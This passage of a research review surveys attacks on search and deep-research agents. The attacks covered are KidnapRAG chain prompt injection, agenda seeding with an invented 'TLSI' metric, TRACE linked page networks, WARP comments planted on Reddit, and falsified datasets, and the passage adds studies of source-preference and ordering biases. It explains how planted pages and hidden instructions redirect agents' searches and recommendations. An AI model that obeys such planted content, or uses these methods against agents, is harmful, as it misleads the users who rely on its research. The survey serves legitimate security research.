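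Unlike FORGE, KidnapRAG is a form of prompt injection. Its documents tell the agent what to search for and, at the end, what to answer. Its attacker also knows more than FORGE's. In the main experiments, the attacker first asked the agent the target question, read the search queries it displayed, and wrote five bait documents for each query.

The researchers tested two agent designs. ReAct is a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker is a more elaborate system for models trained to reason at length. The questions came from three standard collections whose questions require facts from several documents, with 100 questions from each. An attack succeeded if the agent's final output contained a fixed phrase chosen by the attacker. The table gives the success rate, with that of the best of seven earlier attacks in brackets:

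| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% (35%) | 66% (61%) | 54% (53%) |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% (16%) | 78% (21%) | 62% (18%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% (4%) | 57% (18%) | 46% (8%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% (9%) | 53% (7%) | 39% (10%) |

Against ReAct with Qwen, KidnapRAG's chain was hardly better than an older single-step attack, but its advantage was much larger against the other three combinations of agent and model. When an earlier attack failed, the agent typically noticed the conflicting text and went back to the user's question. KidnapRAG made this recovery less likely by giving the agent a new question at every step.

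Spreading the attack across a sequence of documents was important. When Choi and colleagues merged all three roles into a single document, the attack's success rate against WebThinker with QwQ on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6%. Longer chains often worked better, but in the same setting success rose from 19% with no link documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The main results use the best chain length for each combination, chosen on the same 100 questions, so they are somewhat optimistic.

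Diverting an agent can do harm even without giving it a false answer. When the researchers removed the final document, so that the agent never received the attacker's phrase, ReAct with Qwen still answered only 24% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 68% without an attack and 20% under the full attack. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from searching for the wrong things. WebThinker with QwQ lost less accuracy, falling from 71% to 61% without the final document and to 35% with it.

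The attack succeeded less often when the attacker couldn't see the agent's queries, but WebThinker still gave the attacker's phrase in 23% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

We can learn less about misleading reports from these results than from FORGE's. The attacker's phrase was the same for every question and was unrelated to the subject, so a user who had asked about orchids would have noticed at once that something was wrong. FORGE took over a smaller part of the output, but that part was on topic and came with an argument.

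### Simulated searches and older models

In both studies, the planted documents reached the search results more easily than they would on the open web. In FORGE's network setting, they automatically joined the candidates for every subtask. A real search engine would first have to find them, and it might prefer established sites or filter out spam. Pan and colleagues therefore call their scores an upper bound for the network setting. Choi and colleagues searched fixed collections of up to about 5.2 million documents and also assumed that the search system would index whatever the attacker published.

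*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that even a highly relevant new page may not reach an agent on the open web. The attacker in that study instead adds text to forum threads and wiki pages that agents already retrieve often. FORGE needs several documents to appear together, which may be harder to arrange by adding text to existing pages, but neither study tested combining the two attacks.

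The effect also depends on the agent. On the ten questions where FORGE scored 38.5% against GPT Researcher, it averaged 15.9% against DeerFlow and 7.5% against Perplexica, two other open-source systems. The results varied widely by question. Perplexica filters its search results more strictly, and for some questions few or no planted documents got through.

The models are also old. Pan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the plans and GPT-4.1 to write the reports, both released in 2025. Choi and colleagues used open models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might notice that a group of pages has no outside support, or that a search has strayed from the original question.

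In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for product recommendations after planting pages about invented brands. Some pages merely praised a brand, while others backed it up with ratings, certificates and user feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 51.6% of runs when it had seen pages with this backing, compared with 29.7% for plain praise. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 46.8% and 33.3%. Kimi-K3 showed no such increase, with 35.9% for pages with backing and 37.5% for plain praise.

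So apparent corroboration, which FORGE also relies on, can still mislead much newer models. Bi and colleagues did not measure whether the planted pages changed what the agents chose to investigate, and nobody has repeated the transplant with a newer planner.

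## Invented comparison criteria that redirect the research

The attacker in FORGE has to make an agent accept a false story, but an attacker who only wants to promote a product can succeed without doing that much. A research agent comparing products usually takes its criteria from what it reads. In agenda seeding, the attacker invents a criterion and publishes pages that show the promoted product, the target, scoring well on it. The attacker doesn't have to call the target the best product or give the agent any instructions.

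Luo and colleagues tested the idea in an offline sandbox, a closed collection of pages with its own search engine. They did 3,520 runs, including tests of four defences.

### A market with a known best product

The researchers took 20 real types of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes, and invented five models of each. They scored every model on four ordinary buying criteria. One model led on three of the four, which made it the correct answer, and the model in third place became the target. Because none of the brands existed, the agents couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

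A language model then used the scores to write 18 honest pages about each product type: reviews, comparisons, forum threads, buying guides and news articles. The dense setting included all of these pages, while the sparse setting kept only six for the product type in question, as might happen with a product that few people discuss. Each search returned the four pages with the best keyword match.

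The agent worked in up to three rounds, starting with three queries. After each round it took notes, listed open questions and wrote two or three new queries. It then wrote a short report, ranked the products and named a top pick. The researchers ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, with extended reasoning switched off. Each attack ran 100 times per setting, twice per product type with Qwen and DeepSeek and once with Kimi, which cost more.

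All three attacks had the same budget of three new pages on three new sites, and the attacker never knew the agent's queries.

- **Praise (GEO):** An expert review, a comparison and a forum thread all presented the target as the best product overall, with statistics and expert quotations.
- **Praise with an instruction:** The attacker added a sentence to each of these pages asking AI assistants to make the target their top pick.
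- **Agenda seeding:** The first page, the bait, was a buying guide whose recommendations agreed with the honest pages. One extra passage introduced an invented metric that reviewers supposedly overlook, although it matters more for long-term satisfaction than the spec sheet. The guide didn't mention the target. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, gave results for the metric in which the target led by a wide margin.

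### From a buying guide to the top of the ranking

In one run, Kimi-K3 compared portable power stations in the dense setting. The Wattix Grid was the best product and led on three of the four criteria, while the target, the Ampere Flow, led on none. The attacker's metric was the "Transient Load Stability Index" (TLSI).

The agent's first queries were general, and the results included the bait guide and the technical explainer. In the second round, the agent searched for the TLSI by name and found the laboratory report, where the Ampere Flow came out ahead. In its final report, the agent ranked the Ampere Flow first.

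A careful shopper might well have done the same. If a guide is right about everything else and mentions an important measurement that most reviews leave out, looking it up is sensible.

Over all the runs, the results were as follows:

| Setting | Attack | Target was top pick | Best product was top pick | Later query named the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dense | Praise | 0% | 98% | 0% |
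| Dense | Praise with an instruction | 5% | 94% | 0% |
| Dense | Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 72% |
| Sparse | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sparse | Praise | 6% | 93% | 0% |
| Sparse | Praise with an instruction | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Sparse | Agenda seeding | 28% | 64% | 88% |

Agenda seeding also lifted the target into the top two in 24% of dense runs and 35% of sparse runs. Praise alone did so in at most 8% of runs, and praise with the instruction in at most 6%. Agenda seeding improved the target's average rank in 75% of the 40 combinations of product type and setting, compared with 28% for each of the other attacks.

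The differences between the two weaker attacks are too small to interpret. The researchers compared matched runs with and without an attack. In the sparse setting, praise changed the top pick to the target in six runs. If praise had no effect, the chance of all six changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. In the dense setting, praise with an instruction changed the top pick in five runs, and the corresponding chance is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

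The instruction was also a single plain sentence. KidnapRAG, which leads an agent through a chain of instructions, succeeded much more often in its own tests, so the low rates here are weak evidence of how often more elaborate prompt injection would succeed.

### Why a new criterion escapes the majority

The agents read at least one of the attacker's pages praising the target in every run and cited one in at least 99% of runs. They almost always sided with the honest pages, which also covered which product was best overall and contradicted the attacker. No honest page mentioned the TLSI, so the agents could find nothing that contradicted the target's score on it.

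Search engines have had this weakness for years. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) describes search terms that return few or no results, and how manipulators exploit them. One method is to coin a new term, publish pages about it, and then bring it to public attention, often through the news media. Anyone who looks up the term finds mostly the manipulators' pages. In agenda seeding, the bait guide replaces the news coverage, and an agent looks up the term instead of a person.

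A new criterion can reverse a ranking without changing any honest score. Suppose the school district compares two electric buses on price, range, charging time and warranty, with up to ten points for each. Bus A gets 9, 8, 8 and 7, for a total of 32. Bus B gets 7 for everything, for a total of 28. A dealer who wants to sell bus B invents a "cabin balance index" on which B gets 9 points and A gets 3. If the index counts as much as each of the other criteria, B wins by 37 to 35. If the dealer published a false range figure instead, it would have to compete with every honest range test.

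If *w* is the weight of the new index relative to an ordinary criterion, B wins whenever

6*w* > 4

so the district only has to consider the index a little more than two-thirds as important as price. The agents in the experiment didn't add up points like this, but the example separates two ways of resisting the attack. An agent can doubt the scores, or it can accept them and give the criterion little weight.

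Direct praise is sometimes more effective. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted pages among ten search results and asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's product in 39% of cases when one source backed it, 55% when two apparently independent sources did, and 77% when three did. Repeating a single source made no clear difference.

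Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled of the 13 models. Averaged over all types of attack, it endorsed the attacker's product in 31.4% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

The praise in Luo and colleagues' experiment also came from three different sites, so the number of sources can't explain why it failed. It more likely failed because the honest pages agreed with each other unusually closely. They all came from the same table of scores, and without an attack every agent found the best product every time. Real reviewers disagree, so praise would have a better chance of working on the open web, and agenda seeding might have a smaller advantage over it there than in the sandbox.

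Chen and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash was more influenced by hidden evidence than by hidden instructions. When they hid direct orders to recommend a product in a page's code, where a human visitor wouldn't notice them, the model followed the orders in only 2.3% of cases. When they hid supposed evidence for the product in the same places, the model recommended it in 18.2% of cases.

### Mentioning the metric without relying on it

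The three models differed much more under agenda seeding than under the other attacks. Qwen picked the target in 22.5% of dense runs and 47.5% of sparse runs. Kimi picked it in 30% of runs in both settings, but that is only six of 20 runs in each. DeepSeek picked it in 2.5% of dense runs and 7.5% of sparse runs.

DeepSeek mentioned the metric in every report but ranked the target in the top two in only 7.5% of them, compared with 48.8% for Qwen and 35% for Kimi. It seems to have given the new criterion a low weight. The attack usually failed at this weighting step with the other models too. Of all 200 agenda seeding runs, 97.5% ended in a report that mentioned the metric, but only 22% ended with the target as top pick.

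Luo and colleagues conclude that recognizing promotion and judging whether a criterion matters are separate abilities. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this view. When three sources praised a product, DeepSeek-V4-Flash endorsed it in 34.1% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 2.3%. Under agenda seeding, however, Kimi was the more easily misled. The two studies used different versions of the models and different tasks, which limits the comparison.

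DeepSeek's low rates may also overstate how well it protects its users, because the experiment measured the agent's ranking and not what a reader would buy. A shopper who reads DeepSeek's report still learns about an invented metric on which the target leads, and may give that metric more weight than DeepSeek did.

### Does the attack need a hijacked plan?

In most agenda seeding runs, the agent then searched for the invented metric, so the attacker had clearly changed the agent's plan. It is less clear whether this change caused the wrong recommendation. In 40% of dense runs and 82% of sparse runs, the agent had already found one of the two metric pages in the first round, using general queries that the attacker had not influenced. In 53% of dense runs, it first reached them through a follow-up query.

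A later query named the metric in 80% of all agenda seeding runs, while the report mentioned it in 97.5%. So in at least 17.5% of runs, the agent wrote about the metric without having searched for it by name.

The researchers ran two further tests with Qwen and DeepSeek, 80 runs per setting. In the first, they allowed only one round of search, so the agent could not act on anything it had read. In the second, they removed the bait guide and left only the two metric pages.

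| Version of the attack | Target was top pick, dense | Target was top pick, sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Full agenda seeding | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| One round of search | 6.2% | not tested |
| No bait guide | 10.0% | 18.8% |

None of these drops was statistically significant. Limiting the agent to one round cut the attacker's successes from ten to five. Even if all five differences went in the same direction, chance would produce that result about 6% of the time, so the experiment was too small to confirm a halving. The share of reports that mentioned the metric fell from 95% to 65%, which suggests that later rounds help get the metric into the report.

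Removing the bait significantly changed the top picks only in the sparse setting, where the best product lost first place less often (p = 0.035). The target's average rank improved in 52% of the combinations of product type and setting, down from 75% with the bait.

One of the four defences provided similar evidence, since it blocked some searches for the metric but left the target's success rate unchanged. Luo and colleagues conclude that multi-round planning and the bait guide amplify the attack, but the essential step is getting the new criterion into the agent's evidence. Once general queries return the metric pages, the attacker no longer needs to redirect the agent's plan.

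This seems to contradict FORGE's transplant experiment, in which extra planted documents had no effect unless the agent also had the heavily poisoned list of subtasks. Several design differences could explain the disagreement.

The most important difference is probably how easily the agent could find the harmful pages. In the sparse setting, the sandbox held nine pages on the product type, three of them planted. The agent's first three queries returned up to 12 results, so it could come across most of those pages before it revised its plan. In the FORGE experiment, planted documents had to displace results from a real web search for each subtask, which makes a subtask on the attacker's theme much more valuable to the attacker.

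KidnapRAG, whose later documents cover an invented topic, is an even clearer case. When Choi and colleagues removed the bait documents, the attack succeeded less often and did the least damage to the agent's accuracy. Together, the three studies suggest that a corrupted plan matters most when the agent could not otherwise reach the attacker's pages.

The attacks also need different amounts of text. One laboratory report is enough to introduce the TLSI and show that the target leads on it, whereas FORGE spreads its argument over five documents.

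The two studies also measured different kinds of harm. Every additional subtask about the attacker's story can raise FORGE's PRISM score, whereas a top pick is a single decision that one page can change. A poisoned plan might therefore increase the amount of contaminated text in a report, but an attacker might not need one to change the report's recommendation.

The type of question may also matter. FORGE scored lowest on comparisons of methods, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the structure of such comparisons. Agenda seeding takes advantage of that structure, because an agent that compares products criterion by criterion can easily add an invented criterion to its list.

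Neither experiment fully isolates the plan's effect. The transplant had no condition with a clean list of subtasks, and the single-round test removed the agent's later reading as well as its chance to replan. A better test would give the agent a fixed, clean list for all three rounds and leave the metric pages in the collection. If the target still won as often, the hijacked plan would be a side effect of the attack rather than the cause of its success.

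### Linked pages that guide an agent's browsing

An attacker can also use the links on a page to influence what an agent reads next, without prompting a new query. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EcoGEO* with a method called TRACE. For each invented product, they built a small network of pages. The entry page looks like a buying guide. It introduces the product and links to six supporting pages, styled as an official website, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. The supporting pages refer to each other and agree on the product's features.

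The researchers gave agents open-ended shopping questions, 64 from the SafeSearch collection and 121 from the E-Commerce collection. An agent could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The first search returned nine real results from Google and one planted result in fifth place. Later general searches worked the same way, but a search for the product by name returned the attacker's supporting pages because no other pages about it existed.

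For comparison, some agents instead encountered a single product page, or six pages that the researchers had optimized separately and not linked. The table shows how often the agent recommended the invented product:

| Model | Questions | Single page | Six unlinked pages | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SafeSearch | 35.9% | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | E-Commerce | 56.2% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
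| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SafeSearch | 40.6% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | E-Commerce | 52.9% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SafeSearch | 39.1% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | E-Commerce | 61.2% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

These rates are much higher than those for agenda seeding, but they measure something easier to achieve. The product only had to be among the agent's recommendations, not its top pick, and a planted page appeared in the results of every search. The experiment had no known best product, so it can't show whether the advice got worse. TRACE led in all six rows, although the researchers did not repeat the runs or test for statistical significance. With Qwen, its lead over the unlinked pages on the E-Commerce questions was five answers out of 121.

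The links can't explain all of TRACE's advantage. Claude never followed one on the SafeSearch questions and followed one in only 1.7% of the E-Commerce runs, but TRACE still beat the six unlinked pages by about seven points on each set. Part of the reason may be how the entry page looked in the search results. A title such as "Best Wireless Earbuds With ANC Under $100" fits a shopper's question better than the title of a manufacturer's product page. On the SafeSearch questions, GPT-5.1 opened the planted result after its first search in 42.2% of runs with TRACE, compared with 14.1% for the single product page.

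To test the links separately, Ye and colleagues made GPT-5.1 open the entry page first in every run. Adding links to that page raised the recommendation rate from 76.6% to 89.1% on the SafeSearch questions and from 70.2% to 93.4% on the E-Commerce questions. The agent also searched for the product by name slightly less often, apparently because it could click through to the supporting pages. A monitor that checks only an agent's search queries would miss steering through links.

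The attack also worked better when the agent did more research. When the researchers raised GPT-5.1's limits from three searches and three pages to seven of each, the recommendation rate rose from 51.6% to 68.8% on the SafeSearch questions and from 55.4% to 76.9% on the E-Commerce questions. The share of runs in which the agent followed one of the attacker's links rose from 1.6% to 34.4% on SafeSearch and from 10.7% to 32.2% on E-Commerce. But every additional search was guaranteed to return another planted result, which would not be true of a real search engine.

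## Measurements of which sources agents choose

TRACE succeeded partly because the title of its entry page suited the shopper's question. Agents also favour some sources over others when nobody has planted anything, and an attacker who knows these preferences can exploit them. These preferences can affect which pages an agent opens, which pages it cites and what it asks next. Only the last effect clearly changes the agent's plan, and researchers have measured it least.

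### The same text under another name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave twelve language models from six providers pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news story. They attributed each text to a different source and asked which text was better by a stated standard, such as journalistic quality. They controlled for the order of the texts, so a model that judged only the content should have picked each source about half the time.

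The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed on them. Some preferences were reasonable. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source was identified. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle. Models usually treated similar-looking names and web addresses as the same source, and the researchers warn that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted brand.

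The researchers also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a news site that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards articles labelled with the favoured names, even if those articles came from a right-leaning outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

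*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources so that the 13 open models tested couldn't rely on a particular outlet's reputation. Each model saw two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing and had to choose one. The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer. For example, if a model assigns an answer a 50% probability without sources, and 70% when a government agency backs it and a private individual backs its rival, the model's preference for the government agency is 20 percentage points.

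Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of repetition on Gemini 3 Flash, so this weakness may depend on the model or the task.

Neither study let the models search. Both show which of two texts a model picks when someone else has already found them.

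### Passing over the better result

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let twelve agent models write their own queries to a real search engine. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Each search showed the agent up to ten results, each with a title, a short text and a web address. The agent could select any number of them or search again.

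A separate language model, which couldn't see the sources, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

Among the four most frequent sites in each domain, models significantly favoured or avoided the site in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site. The researchers estimated that a favoured site's results typically had a 15-point advantage over an average site's, and that an avoided site's results had an 18-point disadvantage. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

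These preferences often outweighed what the user had asked for. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so only 2% of the time, and with two neutral sites 19% of the time. (All three figures are medians.)

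The researchers used the same runs to decide which sites a model favoured and to count these mistakes, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. To test the influence of the source's name directly, they also hid web addresses and source names and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change.

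The researchers got stronger evidence by swapping the displayed sources of two results and changing nothing else. Both results met the same requirements, but one came from a favoured site and the other from an avoided site. In every model and domain, the same item was chosen more often when it appeared under the favoured site's name. The gain was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though the hotel gain was not significant for some models.

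Song and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models learn to use the source as a shortcut during training. They trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products from invented shops. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the share was 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and when it was 50%, they showed no preference.

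The other explanation is that models fill gaps in the information with what they believe about the source. When a user set a price limit and a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, the favoured shop's share of choices fell in all five models, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the shop had nothing to do with the price barely reduced the preference.

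Both explanations make the preference partly reasonable, since a shop's reputation is evidence when a listing is incomplete. The requirements check used only the title and short text, so a result that appeared to meet fewer requirements may sometimes have been the better buy. But a new or little-known site has no reputation to help it, even when its page contains what the user needs.

The agents in this study couldn't open pages, and each run ended when the agent selected a result. The findings therefore suggest which pages a research agent might open or recommend, but they can't show how a favoured source affects the agent's next question.

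### The order of the pages

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied agents that keep searching after reading something. An early page that supports one side can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more pages on that side and stop before finding counterevidence.

The researchers measure this by giving every available document a score from −1 (against a claim) to +1 (for it). Suppose ten reports deal with whether the school district's electric bus can cope with winter. Four say yes (+1) and six say no (−1), so the average is

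(4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2

If the agent opens three of the favourable reports and one of the unfavourable ones, the average of what it has read is

(3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5

The agent would then conclude that the bus copes well, although most of the available evidence says the opposite.

In the main experiment, two open models searched for evidence on 200 questions from systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies to choose from. The researchers kept the studies the same but ranked either the supporting or opposing ones first. On average, this changed the score of what the agents read by about 0.24, an eighth of the scale.

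This figure describes what the agents opened. Different queries may have contributed to it, but the experiment doesn't show how much. In another 4,800 runs, the researchers varied how the agent selected documents and when it stopped, but not how it wrote its queries.

Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open. It reduced the effect of the ranking by 39%. But it requires a fixed set of documents and a record of how likely each choice was, which outsiders don't have for a commercial agent searching the open web.

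### Pages that agents keep coming back to

Predictable choices help an attacker decide where to plant text. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) simulated the summaries that search engines show above their results. For each of 90 shopping queries, a model cited three results in each of seven variations, which changed such things as the order of the results, the prompt or the model. For 48 queries, at least one result was cited in all seven variations. Choosing three of seven results at random would produce this for only about 2% of queries. However, some results probably deserved a citation every time, so chance is a weak baseline.

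Zhang and colleagues looked for similar regularities in research agents before designing their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). They asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a good restaurant. Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

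An attacker can ask typical questions about a topic, note which editable page keeps appearing, and add a comment there. In one test, the researchers added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search result for a Reddit post about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the post.

The researchers simulated these edits without changing any live pages. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, they added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract shown in the search results. With one edited page per topic, the results were:

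| Agent | Search returned the edited page | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product or service | Report named it, among runs that returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. But in the detailed results, this range appears in the last column, which covers only runs where the search returned the edited page. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the page and 22% to 37% named what the attacker was promoting.

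The simulation assumes that the search engine's snippet would include the new words. A real snippet contains only about 25 words, so it might omit a comment at the end of a long thread. When the researchers instead gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, and edited up to three pages per topic, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented entity. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

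The attack's success also depended on the topic. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page, apparently because other kinds of sites dominated the results. For cryptocurrency investments, they often retrieved and cited the page but seldom recommended the invented currency.

WARP measures what the search returns, what the report cites and what it recommends. Co-STORM stores what it reads and can use it in later turns, so the planted words could also have influenced its later questions, but the study doesn't report whether they did.

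### True pages that answer a different question

The text in WARP was false, but a true page can also mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. The school district's agent might find the correct range for the larger-battery version of the bus and report it as the range of the standard version.

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from each of four standard collections. They changed a detail of each question so that it had a different answer, then added pages answering the changed question to the agent's search results. One original question was how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer was 123, but the added pages gave the 2023 figure, 108. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 108.

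Across the 12 combinations of model and question collection, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi on the XBench collection. Six of the 12 drops were statistically significant. Calling the answers to the changed questions "true" slightly overstates their accuracy, since human checkers could confirm only 34 of the 40 they sampled. None of the 40 correctly answered the original question.

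The models differed greatly in how often they opened the added pages. In 100 runs per model on XBench, these pages appeared in the search results every time. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in only two. Yet Gemini gave the wrong answer from these pages in 7.7% of its XBench runs, so it probably took some of those answers from the snippets alone, which a count of opened pages would miss.

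In one case, the added material clearly changed what the agent Tongyi searched for next. The user wanted the identification number of a chemical in PubChem, a public database. The added pages gave the chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi recognized this as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and reported the number of the wrong one. The researchers describe this as a single example and don't report how often it happened.

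The same mechanism can be useful. On another collection, the added pages raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one of these runs, Gemini had to name the main character of a video game but had identified the wrong game. An added page gave the title of the right game, and Gemini used it to work out the character. Blocking every query that such a page prompts would also have prevented this correct answer.

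### Planted datasets

An agent that analyses data must also choose which dataset to use. For *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) made falsified versions of real datasets on five social questions, such as discrimination in hiring and the safety of self-driving cars. For instance, the real data on traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, and the researchers invented figures up to 2024. Each false dataset came with a file containing an argument for the attacker's conclusion.

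Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) then researched these questions. One author falsified the data, and another separately wrote the research requests without mentioning any dataset. The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In 50% of all runs, its false findings reached the report without any warning about the data. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to an error in method rather than deliberate manipulation.

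Whether the false data contradicted the real finding or exaggerated it made no measurable difference. The wording of the request had a larger effect, with 61% of runs ending in a false conclusion after a short, neutral request and 27% after a request for a critical analysis. Part of this improvement came from agents not finding or downloading the dataset. Critical requests didn't reliably make the agents better at recognizing manipulation.

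The download rate is probably higher than it would be in practice. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept it in private repositories and gave the agents a search tool that made the repositories look public. They told the agents to use this tool before searching the wider internet. The agents still had to choose among many results, but the attacker didn't have to compete in an ordinary web search.

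For a more thorough check, the researchers instructed the agents to examine where each dataset came from, compare it with related data, look for statistical anomalies and consider deliberate manipulation. No false finding then reached a report without a warning, although the agents still used the false dataset in 40% of runs. In three cases, the check led to a mistaken recommendation against a genuine dataset.

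The study follows the false data from search to conclusion in more detail than most, but doesn't measure whether the data led to new research questions. The closest evidence is that some agents began to doubt the methods behind the genuine dataset after reading the attacker's file. This doubt could change what an agent investigates next, but the researchers report it only as an observation, without a rate.

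### Evidence from deployed products

Zhang and colleagues also put their 176 questions to OpenAI's and Google's agents, but recorded only which pages the reports cited. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Google's agent but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's. Google's agent cited 102 user-written pages for more than one question on the same topic, so an attacker could predict some of its sources. It is unknown whether editing one of those pages would change the agent's reports.

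Their paper also gives evidence from real use. Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, once recommended putting glue on pizza because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting there to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack on Co-STORM with 460 questions based on posts in these communities. In 10% of cases, Co-STORM's report recommended a supplement that doesn't exist.

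None of these real cases shows a planted page changing what a deployed agent investigated next. The pizza case concerns a short summary, and the moderators could see the posts but not their effect on any agent's searches. Outsiders would also have difficulty documenting such a change, because a report can cite a forum thread without showing whether the thread led the agent to a new query.

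## Experiments on anchoring, past work and the user's hypothesis

Researchers can find out what led an agent to a query or answer by running it twice on the same question and changing one thing it sees. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did this with ten models and 1,000 small invented worlds.

Each world contains 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. The people and events in them are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory, and the researchers know which answer each document supports. The agent has a keyword search, which returns up to three results with snippets, and a tool that opens one document in full. Xiao and Yu kept each world's question and documents fixed and changed one of three starting conditions: the order of the first results, the record of earlier work, or a hypothesis from the user. Each experiment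 used 200 worlds. Xiao and Yu used the other 400 worlds to vary the number of misleading documents in the test of result order.

### The order of the first results

One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The agent's first search always returns one document for each candidate and one unrelated document, and only the order of the two conflicting documents changes.

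Putting the misleading document first made agents adopt the wrong answer more often. Xiao and Yu detected this effect in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) to 66 (MiniMax M2.5). It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain.

The effect nearly vanished when the models received all five relevant documents in full at the start instead of having to search for them. Order then made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. This suggests that order does harm mainly during search, but the comparison changes several things at once. The models saw full texts instead of snippets, saw more evidence, and didn't have to spend a limited budget on opening documents.

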